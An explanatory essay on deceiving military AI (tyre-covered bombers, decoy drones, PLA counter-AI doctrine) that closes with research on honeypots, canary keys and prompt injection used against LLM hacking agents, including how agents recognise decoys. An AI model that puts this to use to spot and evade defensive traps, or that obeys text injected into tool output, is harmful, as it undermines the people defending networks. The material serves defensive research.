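A seeker that accepts any score above 0.7 would reject the real wing and accept the painted one. The painted wing gets the maximum score although it is only half as bright, because the formula ignores overall contrast. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels, next to a real one covered in tyres. The War Zone also describes a painted submarine with a fake sail (the tower on its hull) at a naval base. Paint shows up in infrared only when it is warmer or cooler than the ground around it, so the silhouettes may work better at some hours than others.

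The tyres are an example of novelty, and the silhouettes are an example of mimicry. A seeker like this need not use machine learning. Its stored pictures are its training distribution in the wider sense, like the library in an aircraft's warning receiver. Planners with a recent satellite image could load a picture of the bomber with its tyres on, but this would help only until the defenders rearranged the tyres.

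### Six months to retrain, one day to change

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said at a think-tank event in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings (transcript, CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The War Zone reported this as American confirmation of its own explanation for the tyres. But Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", and in that remark she named neither Russia nor any missile and gave no test results. She was also discussing programs that search large collections of images, which work differently from a missile that relies on stored pictures. Nobody has published a measurement of how well tyres work against either.

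Russia may still have had good reason to use the tyres. Old tyres cost almost nothing, and Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, so even a small chance of saving one of the bombers would justify the effort.

Moore's main point was that defenders adapt slowly. Engineers might update a model only twice a year, she said, while the enemy starts to cover equipment with tarpaulins or changes its vehicles. If the engineers need six months to teach the model about tyres, the enemy can reply the next day, "OK, I'll put something else on top," and the model would then be up to date for about one day in 180.

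More generally, suppose that the enemy changes the covering every $\tau$ days and the defender's adaptation time is $T$. The model can handle the current covering for a share

$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{\tau}\right)$$

of the time. If the covering changes monthly, a defender who needs six months never catches up, while one who needs a week is up to date 77% of the time. At the same event the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar's view that models must change every week because Russian tactics do. Developers of self-driving cars have it easier, he added, since stop signs will still be red next week.

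The formula underestimates the defender in one respect. Old pictures stay in the training set, so a model that has learned to recognise aircraft under tyres, tarpaulins and netting might also recognise them under the next covering. This is uncertain, because training KataGo on known attacks did little to protect it from variations. The enemy also has to find out that the old covering has stopped working, and may learn this only by losing an aircraft.

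Central Command wanted its own staff to label new images and retrain models without an engineer. About 100 companies applied to a competition for such tools, and Moore's team chose five to test with five groups of users. The vendors could not talk to the users during the trial. Retraining suits aircraft covered in tyres well, because a person can still see the aircraft underneath and label it correctly. Ukrainian companies have taken a related approach. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that they train small models on small datasets instead of building large general ones.

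### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, small Ukrainian drones attacked bombers deep inside Russia. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, had spent 18 months smuggling the drones in. It hid them in wooden cabins on trucks and opened the cabin roofs by remote control near the air bases. The trucks' Russian drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying.

The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) found tyres on the wings of aircraft at Olenya, in the Arctic, and on one of two A-50 radar planes at Ivanovo. The other A-50 had what looked like sandbags on its wings, which fit physical protection at least as well as an attempt to confuse a camera. Drones reached the radar domes of both A-50s.

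Whether this counts against the tyres depends on who or what was steering the drones. The SSU wrote in its statement on the footage that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that the warhead went off automatically at the chosen target. Following a planned route doesn't require a drone to recognise an aircraft. The defence intelligence company Janes notes in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the drones' autopilot software can fly to programmed waypoints, and judges that operators probably took manual control for the final approach. The think tank CEPA also describes operators steering the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, and finds "no direct evidence" that machine vision guided the last phase.

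The story that AI picked out the bombers comes mainly from press reports about a museum. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* repeats a claim by the news account Clash Report that Ukraine developed its targeting algorithms using old Soviet bombers on display in Poltava. Bondar considers this likely in CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. She writes that such models could have helped operators aim at fuel tanks and missile mounts, but that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strike. If the reports are true, the training pictures probably showed bare wings, and the tyres on the aircraft at Olenya would have put them out of distribution.

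The extent of the damage is also disputed. SSU's *June 1, 2025* says that 117 drones destroyed 41 aircraft at four bases, but the agency had earlier said that 41 were hit and most were beyond repair. Janes matched the videos to satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Two American officials told Reuters that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of them destroyed (*Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). According to The Insider, one group of Ukrainian analysts saw attacks on 25 aircraft in the footage, and another counted 22 or 23 hit.

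So tyres did not protect aircraft from drones that people were probably flying. A pilot watching live video can recognise a bomber under tyres, and the tyres do not change where the wings and radar domes are. The operation is therefore poor evidence of how well tyres would work against a Storm Shadow's seeker or a drone that chose its own target.

### Decoy drones

Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed decoys along with its Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that it now builds itself. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) explains that two of these decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a Luneburg lens, which makes them look enough like armed drones on radar that defenders treat them as threats. The lens is a ball, usually of layered plastic, that focuses radio waves onto its far side. A metal coating there reflects the waves back towards the radar, so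 a small object returns a strong echo, as with the corner reflectors in RAND's radar tests.

Unlike the foil over Hamburg, a Gerbera keeps flying, so a radar cannot use speed to filter it out. It combines mimicry with saturation, and it misleads both the radar and the crew who read the screen. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these swarms. He also links to a report by the news agency Ukrinform in which the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat puts the share at about 40%. If half the drones are decoys, a defender who cannot tell which are which wastes about half their shots.

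The shots can cost far more than the decoys. If the defender uses $n$ interceptors at price $c_I$ on each decoy of price $c_D$, the exchange ratio is

$$R = \frac{n\,c_I}{c_D}.$$

Maurin puts the decoys below $10,000 each and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million. Take $300,000 for the missile, near the bottom of his range, and one missile per decoy. The defender then spends at least $30 for every dollar that Russia spends. Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that hunts other drones, costs about $2,500. With one Sting per decoy, $R$ falls to 0.25 if the decoy costs the full $10,000, and the two sides break even at four Stings. (Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in ratios that favour them.)

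The ratio leaves out what happens if the defender holds fire. Let $p$ be the chance that an approaching drone is armed and $D$ the damage an armed one would do. An interceptor that never misses is worth firing when

$$pD > c_I .$$

Suppose that $D$ is $1 million and half the drones are decoys. A missile is then worth using only if it costs less than $500,000, and the missile in the example is barely worth using after allowing for a few misses. A Sting is worth using as long as more than one drone in 400 is armed. With cheap interceptors, the defender can therefore counter saturation without knowing which drones are real, provided there are enough interceptors and crews for all of them.

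Ukraine has deployed interceptor drones in growing numbers since the end of 2025, at least a year after the decoys first appeared. By February 2026 these interceptors were responsible for about a third of the drones brought down, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. Ukraine stopped 87% of all drones that month, up from 83% in January. On the four nights when Russia sent around 400 drones, the rate never fell below 89%, so larger swarms did not overwhelm the defence. If these percentages include decoys, using a missile to shoot down a foam drone raises the rate, even though the decoy was sent to make Ukraine use up missiles.

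Ukraine uses the same trick. It builds a long-range decoy of its own, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

### From decoy to weapon

In November 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of wreckage from the Gerbera-2, a larger version of the Gerbera decoy drone. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that it has a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km. It also has a rear-facing camera to spot interceptor drones, which suggests that cheap interceptors had become a serious problem for Russia.

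An armed Gerbera also makes what Ukrainian crews had learned about the decoy version less reliable. A crew short of interceptors could sensibly let a known decoy pass, but doing so is now dangerous if the two look alike on a screen, because the crew may mistake the weapon for the decoy. This would reverse the usual mimicry, in which a decoy passes for a weapon. Russia may simply have wanted another cheap weapon, however, and the new model is bigger, which could help crews tell the two apart.

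Russia has come to depend more on speed. Ihnat said that it launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones in October 2026, along with 4,740 propeller-driven ones. The jets fly higher and reach up to 600 km/h, and they don't need to deceive the defenders if interceptors cannot catch them. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in late November Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the other drones, a group that includes decoys. About 255 jets got through, compared with roughly 70 of the other drones.

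### Inflatable tanks and mannequins

Decoys on the ground have also multiplied. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* ("Russian dummies in the Ukraine war"), reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable tanks, aircraft, guns and launchers, mostly from China, under a customs code that indicates plastic sheeting. These full-size decoys can imitate a vehicle's heat and radio emissions and deceive radar. Russia uses them to draw Ukrainian reconnaissance drones away from real equipment.

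Heat and radio emissions matter because a second sensor is the obvious way to check for a dummy that only looks right. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that nobody would believe in an inflatable F-35 on its own. He said a decoy also has to copy a "pattern of life", meaning the daily activity around a real aircraft. Anyone who watches a dummy tank for a week can see that it never moves, leaves no tracks and receives no fuel, but a drone that flies past once can't observe that history.

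The dummies reported in November 2026 were much simpler. Russian troops had placed mannequins dressed in military gear at improvised positions along roads in occupied territory, to look like the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, who thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves.

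That is only one guess about the motive. Ukraine had been striking trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front since the spring, and in May its drones also hit the mobile teams sent to protect them. Dummies could draw some of those attacks, whether a person or software aims the drone. They might also deter human pilots by making a road look well defended. An unheated mannequin would look wrong on a thermal camera, but it could easily pass for a soldier if the drone has only an ordinary camera or the pilot sees only a few seconds of poor video.

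The AI explanation is still plausible. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that machine learning is easiest to put on drones when engineers train it for specific, predictable tasks, such as recognising an image or homing in on a target. A model trained to find people in uniform beside a road would not have learned to reject mannequins unless its training data included some.

### Who or what was fooled

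Deception is still easiest to prove when the target is a person. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, describes a night at Pokrovsk in January 2025 when his command post did not know who held a trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. The Ukrainians then knew that the Russians had taken the trench.

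| Trick | Method | Evidence that it fooled people or machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on aircraft | Novelty | Machines, according to Moore, who gave no figures; human pilots probably hit aircraft with tyres on |
| Painted silhouettes | Mimicry | No known success against machines; people spotted them in satellite images |
| Drones hidden in truck cabins | Mimicry | People |
| Gerbera and Parodiya | Mimicry and saturation | Both: radars and their crews |
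| Armed Gerbera-2 | Possibly mimicry | None published |
| Inflatable vehicles | Mimicry | Reportedly both, though without counts |
| Mannequins | Mimicry | None published |
| False radio call | Mimicry | People |

The evidence on whether machines were fooled has gaps because a classifier's mistakes stay in its logs, which neither army has a reason to publish, whereas a soldier who is tricked into leaving a bunker is visible from the air. The gaps don't show that machines are harder to fool.

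Maurin wants forces to aim deception at the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets, as well as at the enemy commander. He describes the effect on classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He hypothesises that a decoy will either create a false picture or at least use up analysts' attention and computing capacity before the system rejects it. He also expects the advantage to shrink after a decoy's first appearances, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

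Some tricks are easier to confirm than others. Gerberas leave wreckage that Ukrainian specialists can take apart, and a pilot who hits an inflatable tank may see it collapse. A drone that picks its own target and explodes on a mannequin may send nothing back. Unless another drone films the result, its makers would have no record of the mistake, and the next drone would use the same model.

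## China's plans for misleading enemy AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use decoys in exercises as part of what Chinese military writers call *counter-AI warfare*. An exercise can teach an army more than a battle about whether its decoys work, because the umpires know which targets were real. Two American analysts, Singer and Graham (2025), described the PLA's plans in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, drawing on Chinese military studies and on PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper. In May 2025 PLA Daily argued that the surest way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

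### Data, algorithms and computing power

Attacks on data change what the enemy system observes or learns from. Troops can coat a vehicle so that it looks different to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or give it emitters that copy another vehicle's signals and engine vibration. They can also feed junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power may be "hard-kill", such as missile strikes on data centres, or "soft-kill", such as electromagnetic noise that keeps processors busy.

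This scheme tells a planner what to attack. Sorting the same techniques by how they work gives a different picture:

| Technique | Target in the PLA scheme | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating another vehicle's appearance, heat or vibration | Data | Deliberate shift (mimicry) |
| Flooding live sensors with junk | Data | Deliberate shift (saturation) |
| Slipping corrupted examples into training data | Data | Data poisoning |
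| Inputs computed to mislead a model | Algorithms | Crafted perturbation |
| Unexpected manoeuvre | Algorithms | Deliberate shift (novelty) |
| Electromagnetic noise | Computing power | Jamming, with some saturation |
| Strikes on data centres and links | Computing power | Physical or cyber attack |

Some techniques fit more than one description. Junk data, for example, becomes poisoning if the enemy later trains on it. The PLA's writers also want to disrupt the "reward" signals that guide some AI systems, so that those systems waste time on fruitless searches. A drone that scores points for each new vehicle it finds might keep circling a field of dummies. This is deliberate shift, and if the drone is still learning from those points, the dummies also poison its training.

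Attacks on computing power can succeed even if the enemy's classifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a system can examine 200 objects a minute and normally encounters 150. The opponent adds 850 false ones, which the classifier would correctly reject. If the system examines objects as they arrive, it now gets to only a fifth of them, including about 30 of the original 150. Maurin suggested for this reason that even a decoy the system rejects may be worth deploying.

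Coatings and decoys require no access to the enemy's files or models, and Chinese companies already sell them. According to Singer and Graham, Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. This part of the plan therefore needs no new technology, although the advertisements aren't evidence of how well the products work.

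### Manoeuvring against a model's expectations

PLA analysts advise planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, then move in ways that don't fit the patterns those algorithms learned. For example, a model may identify a missile launcher partly by the radar and supply trucks that usually travel with it, so the launcher would be harder to identify if it travelled without them among civilian lorries. Another program might forecast a brigade's route from its past exercises, and the brigade could make that forecast wrong by going another way.

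However, the unusual route can itself become a pattern. In an invented example, a brigade gains 10 points by advancing along a road and 6 by crossing a marsh, which is slower. It gains nothing if the defender is waiting on its route. The defender can guard only one route and uses a program to choose which.

| How the program chooses | Brigade's best reply | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always guards the road | Always cross the marsh | 6 |
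| Guards whichever route the brigade used last | Alternate | 8 |
| Guards the road at random, five times in eight | Either route | 3.75 |

The program that updates after every advance does worse than the one that never updates, because the brigade can steer it. The third program does best because the brigade averages 3.75 by either route ($10 \times \tfrac{3}{8}$ on the road, $6 \times \tfrac{5}{8}$ in the marsh). The brigade can also protect itself against a program that predicts well by choosing its route at random, with a 3/8 chance of taking the road. It then averages 3.75 whatever the defender does. A commander who wants to stay unpredictable therefore has to vary the choice, which includes sometimes making the obvious one.

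Real armies also have practical reasons for their habits. Units that leave the usual formation may outrun their fuel or air defences, and crews perform badly at manoeuvres they haven't practised. If they do practise, satellites may see them. China last fought a major war in 1979, so foreign models of how its army moves must rely heavily on its exercises. The PLA could rehearse one way of fighting in view of satellites and keep another for war, which would be conditioning, but nobody has shown that it does.

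PLA Daily expects people, rather than AI, to come up with original ideas. In an article at the end of 2024, it said that commanders can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, whereas AI operates within set limits. It preferred that humans plan and AI execute (summarised in The Week, *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps*, 2025). But FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that China has turned to AI, including war games and predictive models, to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience. Officers who learned to command from such models may find it hard to surprise an enemy with similar models.

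### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

The most detailed example comes from an undated night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red Force represented the PLA and the Blue Force the enemy, as is usual in Chinese exercises according to T2COM (2026), the US Army's training command. Blue fired at Red's artillery in waves, and smoke rose from batteries that it seemed to have destroyed. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

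The Red commander said he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. These misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and drew fire away from Red's guns. Firing at the decoys also exposed Blue's own guns as targets, because radar can track a shell in flight and calculate where it came from.

People usually discover decoys by investigating false alarms, but at Zhurihe the smoke made each wasted shot look like a success, and Blue apparently noticed nothing until the controllers stopped the exercise. In a real battle, Blue's crews would have seen their own guns being hit and might have moved sooner, so the reported losses may be too high.

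Singer and Graham relay the Chinese side's version of events. They do not give the number of decoys or shells, or say whether a person checked the targets before Blue fired. The result also flatters the PLA, whose side defeated an enemy that used AI. But an American brigade from the 10th Mountain Division used much the same trick in an exercise described in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*. It combined inflatable guns with false radio signals, so that its opponents attacked and revealed their positions. The method is evidently practical in exercises, though neither case shows how much the AI contributed to the mistake.

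Speed may be part of that contribution. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, US Army captain Dolan (2025) observes that in Ukraine detection often leads to an immediate attack. An army that fires within a minute of finding a gun has little time to send a drone for a second look. It could check doubtful targets first, but real guns may move away in the meantime.

The PLA also trains its forces to recognise decoys. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 proposes a way for underwater drones attacking a ship to ignore acoustic decoys.

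### Teaching officers to overrule their own systems

In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended adding deceptions to simulations and holding war games in which officers practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Later commentary described war games in which instructors can see when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

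Whether such training helps depends on how often officers overrule good advice as well. Suppose there are two possible decisions and the AI chooses the right one with probability $a$. The officer overrules a share $h$ of its wrong choices and a share $f$ of its right ones. The officer then changes the proportion of right decisions by

$$(1-a)h - af .$$

Suppose an officer corrects 60% of an AI's mistakes but also overrules 10% of its good advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the officer lowers the share of correct decisions to 87%. If enemy deception has cut the AI's accuracy to 50%, the same officer raises the share of correct decisions to 75%. In this example, the officer improves results only when the AI's accuracy is below about 86%.

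Officers therefore need some way to tell when they are being deceived. Training could make this harder. If most simulations contain a trick, officers may learn to distrust the system about as often as was right in training, and keep doing so on days when nobody is deceiving them. A machine can have the same problem when the mix of situations in its training differs from the mix in war. War games could reduce the problem by including many ordinary cases and by giving officers credit for not overriding good advice.

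An AI that agrees too readily would defeat the purpose of the training. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports another PLA Daily warning, about models that endorse their users' errors. If an officer mistook a decoy for a gun and asked such a model for a second opinion, it might confidently confirm the mistake.

### How much the published plans show

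Chinese interest in attacking algorithms is not new. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American survey of Chinese writing, reports that some writers expected armies to influence an enemy's perceptions by denying, degrading and manipulating data and algorithms. These expectations are weak evidence of what the PLA can do. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects from AI. It adds that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around inexperience and immature doctrine.

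Official articles can also serve as signals to foreign readers. According to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese publications, a People's Daily article of 1 January 2026 recommends AI-generated decoys, frequency hopping and quantum encryption, and concludes that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from theory into deployment. China could benefit from such claims even if they were exaggerated, because an enemy who thinks any detected launcher may be a dummy will hesitate or waste time checking. North Vietnam similarly kept its MiGs on the ground after one ambush.

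The PLA would have little reason to publish the details of a trick that works, since an enemy could train against it. Its public writing therefore probably describes general methods and leaves out the signals or manoeuvres that matter most. That makes it a poor guide to what the PLA can do. The PLA may be less capable than its newspapers suggest, or may have methods that never appear in them. The drills are better evidence of what it intends, because they take up training time. There is no public evidence that the PLA has used any of these methods in combat against a modern opponent.

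### American plans and defences

American officers and analysts have made many of the same proposals. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Drones suit the work because a commander can send them where the enemy is likely to shoot. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* calls for the Army to revive its "ghost armies", units that specialise in deception. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that ordinary soldiers should also use more deception, because small units cannot rely on hiding alone when a drone that spots one fighting position can bring down fire from much larger formations.

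The idea has an Australian precedent. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (Layton, 2021) proposed that AI's main use in combat for some years would be to "find and fool". AI is very good at finding objects in cluttered surroundings, but an opponent can fool it, so each side would use AI to find the other while trying to mislead the other's AI. Layton applied this to battles at sea, on land and in the air before there was much combat experience to test it.

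An article from the U.S. Naval Institute discusses how American warships might hide from Chinese recognition software. If a model has learned that destroyers are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, repainting a destroyer could make the model mistake it for a container ship. The article also suggests that a few well-placed patches of paint might be enough. RAND's experiments cast doubt on this for distant cameras, which blur small patterns, but a new colour across the whole hull would still be visible.

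The Naval Institute article urges the Navy to start disguising its ships now, because China is already training its systems on pictures of American ships. But whenever China photographs and identifies a disguised ship, it gains another training example. The article also proposes removable structures, which would let the Navy show the disguise less often.

Some proposals go beyond disguise. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of enemy AI. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by Zhang Zhiwei in Taiwan, recommends using data pollution and tactical deception against the PLA's AI war-gaming systems. Zhang warns that these systems can infer missing information about a battle, which could make it harder for Taiwan's navy to preserve its forces by hiding them.

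For defence, Singer and Graham point to existing American research programmes. DARPA's GARD studies how to resist adversarial attacks, and TrojAI, run by the intelligence agencies' research body IARPA, studies how to find backdoors. These two programmes cover crafted perturbations and one kind of poisoning. DARPA's SAIL-ON, the programme behind Scenario Zero and the Monopoly tests, is closer to the problem of unexpected manoeuvre, because its agents have to notice that familiar rules no longer hold and change their plans.

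Singer and Graham also recommend giving the units that play the enemy in American exercises their own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and including both real and fake targets in every major exercise. These units could look for the changes that a particular system handles worst, which the SAIL-ON evaluators did not do.

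## Decoys against AI hackers

Armies rarely publish how well their decoys work, but computer-security researchers can run the same deception hundreds of times and count the results. Their newest targets are hacking agents built on general-purpose language models. These agents are more versatile than image classifiers because they can form a theory about an unfamiliar machine and test it. If that ability protects a system from being deliberately pushed out of distribution, these experiments should show it.

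### How an agent works through a network

A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to a program that runs the commands it writes. The agent then repeats a cycle: it observes, plans, acts and reads the result. For example, it might scan a company's network, find four servers, choose the one with the oldest software and try to log in. If it gets in and finds a file that mentions another server's password, it tries that server next. Each action depends on everything the agent has read and done so far:

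$$a_{t+1} = \pi(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions, and $\pi$ for the model with its instructions. The defender cannot change $\pi$ but owns the network, and therefore controls many of the observations.

A *honeypot* is a fake machine or service that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. A *canary credential* is a planted password or key that raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Defenders can also leave false documents, or run a service that generates new pages for as long as an attacking agent keeps requesting them. Most of these are forms of mimicry, and the endless pages add saturation. The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) moves a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the real service.

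### False surroundings and planted instructions

Some defenders use *prompt injection*, hiding text in a server's replies that instructs any language model reading it to stop, reveal itself or run a particular command. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used prompt injection and measurements of how quickly each attacker replied to look for AI agents attacking a public honeypot run by Palisade Research. In a trial lasting a few weeks, they recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and found six possible AI agents. That count is two years old, so it is weak evidence of how common such agents are now.

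A planted instruction is closer to a crafted perturbation than to deliberate shift, because it exploits the way a model processes text. A false password file would also mislead a human hacker, but an instruction addressed to language models would not. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. They cannot train an agent to ignore what it finds on a network, because it needs that information to carry out its attack.

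Many defences combine decoys with text aimed at language models. Mantis, the system in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), puts injected instructions inside decoys. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) exploits models' biases, limited memory and ways of splitting text into pieces. It reports complete success in protecting eleven test machines, mostly without injected instructions. But much of its method consists of strings written to disrupt language models, so its results are weak evidence about decoys that would also fool a person.

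### Zero Energy

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how capable such agents are when nobody interferes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain control of the research department's systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

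The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that helped them: AISI had switched off their safeguards, a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network ran automated protection software but had no person or AI responding to alarms. The test therefore doesn't show how these models would cope with deception, because a decoy's alarm is useful only if a defender acts on it.

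The running times do suggest how much opportunity a defender would have. Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of touching a decoy in each hour it spends on the network. Its chance of touching at least one in $t$ hours is

$$1 - 0.95^t .$$

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, which gives 89%. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, which gives 55%, and its fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes gives 24%. If the newer model is faster because it takes fewer wrong turns, decoys will catch it less often even if it is no better at recognising them. If it takes the same steps more quickly, it will touch as many decoys but leave defenders less time to respond.

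### Taking the bait

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) measured what decoys add to ordinary security. The target was an invented database of records, and the decoys contained no hidden instructions. In a first trial, a small language model could reach both the decoys and a real key that the server leaked by mistake. It read the real key and copied the records in six requests without touching a decoy. The trial was a single session in each of two set-ups, but it shows why decoys may achieve nothing when a real key is also exposed.

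Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 for each of three defences:

| Defence | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the system caught and blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| None: the server leaks a real key | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak replaced by a canary key | 0 | 19 |

Ghifiardi concludes that closing the leak prevented the thefts and that the decoy added detection. However, closing the only leak had already reduced thefts to zero, so the experiment could not have shown the decoy preventing any more. Real networks have weaknesses that their owners don't know about, as Zero Energy did, and there an early alarm might stop a theft. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a honeypot alarm led the system to block the attacker within about a third of a second. The agents in the 60 sessions were also told where to look, so 19 out of 20 probably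 overstates how often an agent would find the bait by itself.

More elaborate traps respond to the agent. AgentSnare chooses false files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and leads it to a decoy machine simulated by a language model. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites AgentSnare's result that agents given three attempts at each of 15 benchmark tasks never exploited the real target. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy whose false replies build on one another. Its developers tested it on eight attack agents in an application that also had a real weakness. The security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity have also found that AI models often fall for decoys. Chee (2026) adds in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that AI attacks are strongest at breaking in and weaker at the later stages.

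### Nine traps and seven models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, published in October 2026, covers newer ones. Tracebit, which sells decoys, gave agents limited access to a cloud computing account and two hours to gain more privileges, read data or run code. It tested seven models against nine traps, separately and together. One trap required the agent to crack layers of encryption, and another was a slow password-recovery service.

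*‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that traps for AI hackers reduced successful attacks by up to 91% and raised the cost of each success 23-fold. With all nine traps, GPT-6 Astra spent nearly nine times as long as without them and completed fewer than half as many objectives. The figures come from a vendor, and the two-hour limit makes any trap that wastes time look more effective. Some of the traps also resemble planted instructions, including one that tries to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

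The higher cost may not deter many attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, and 23 times that is about $3,900, which is little for control of a company's research network. The delay could matter more, because nine times the median of 15.4 hours is almost six days, long enough for security staff to notice and respond. The two tests differ too much for these figures to be a forecast, but they suggest that decoys protect a network mainly by slowing attackers down, and so depend on defenders responding in time.

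### Recognising a decoy

Language models are trained on plenty of text about honeypots. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested in *Rouxii* whether models use that knowledge. They ran three open-weight models against networks that mixed real services with three widely used open-source honeypots. One version of the agent received only the raw replies from each service, while the other also received a list of known signs of a honeypot and a rule for interpreting them.

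The first version correctly identified 19% of the decoys and the second 97%, though both had collected nearly the same evidence. The models had the signs available but seldom took them as a reason for doubt without a prompt. Similarly, KataGo failed to save its endangered loops although a move that would have saved them was available.

Models also seem to recognise decoys more easily when they imitate familiar systems. Without help, Google's Gemma recognised the fake remote-login server in all 48 cases but recognised none of 288 imitations of industrial equipment and its web pages. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more training data about common office systems. A general-purpose model's training distribution is very broad but still includes little about some systems, and a defender can build decoys that imitate those.

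The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because the second version mostly had to apply a rule the researchers had supplied, to decoys whose flaws other researchers had already published. A carefully customised decoy might show none of those flaws. If it looks exactly like a real server, reasoning cannot help until the agent finds a test that tells them apart, just as no classifier could tell the perfect tank decoys from real ones in the earlier invented example.

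It is unclear whether stronger models recognise decoys better. The three models in *Rouxii* were of similar size, and unprompted they identified between 14% and 26% of the decoys. In Tracebit's results, the combined traps slowed GPT-6 Astra considerably, but one trap, a false security report, seems to have sped it up. In another run, a model called GLM identified a decoy service as effectively endless, but only after falling into the trap. Nobody seems to have tested successive models from one developer against the same unfamiliar decoys, which would be the most direct way to find out.

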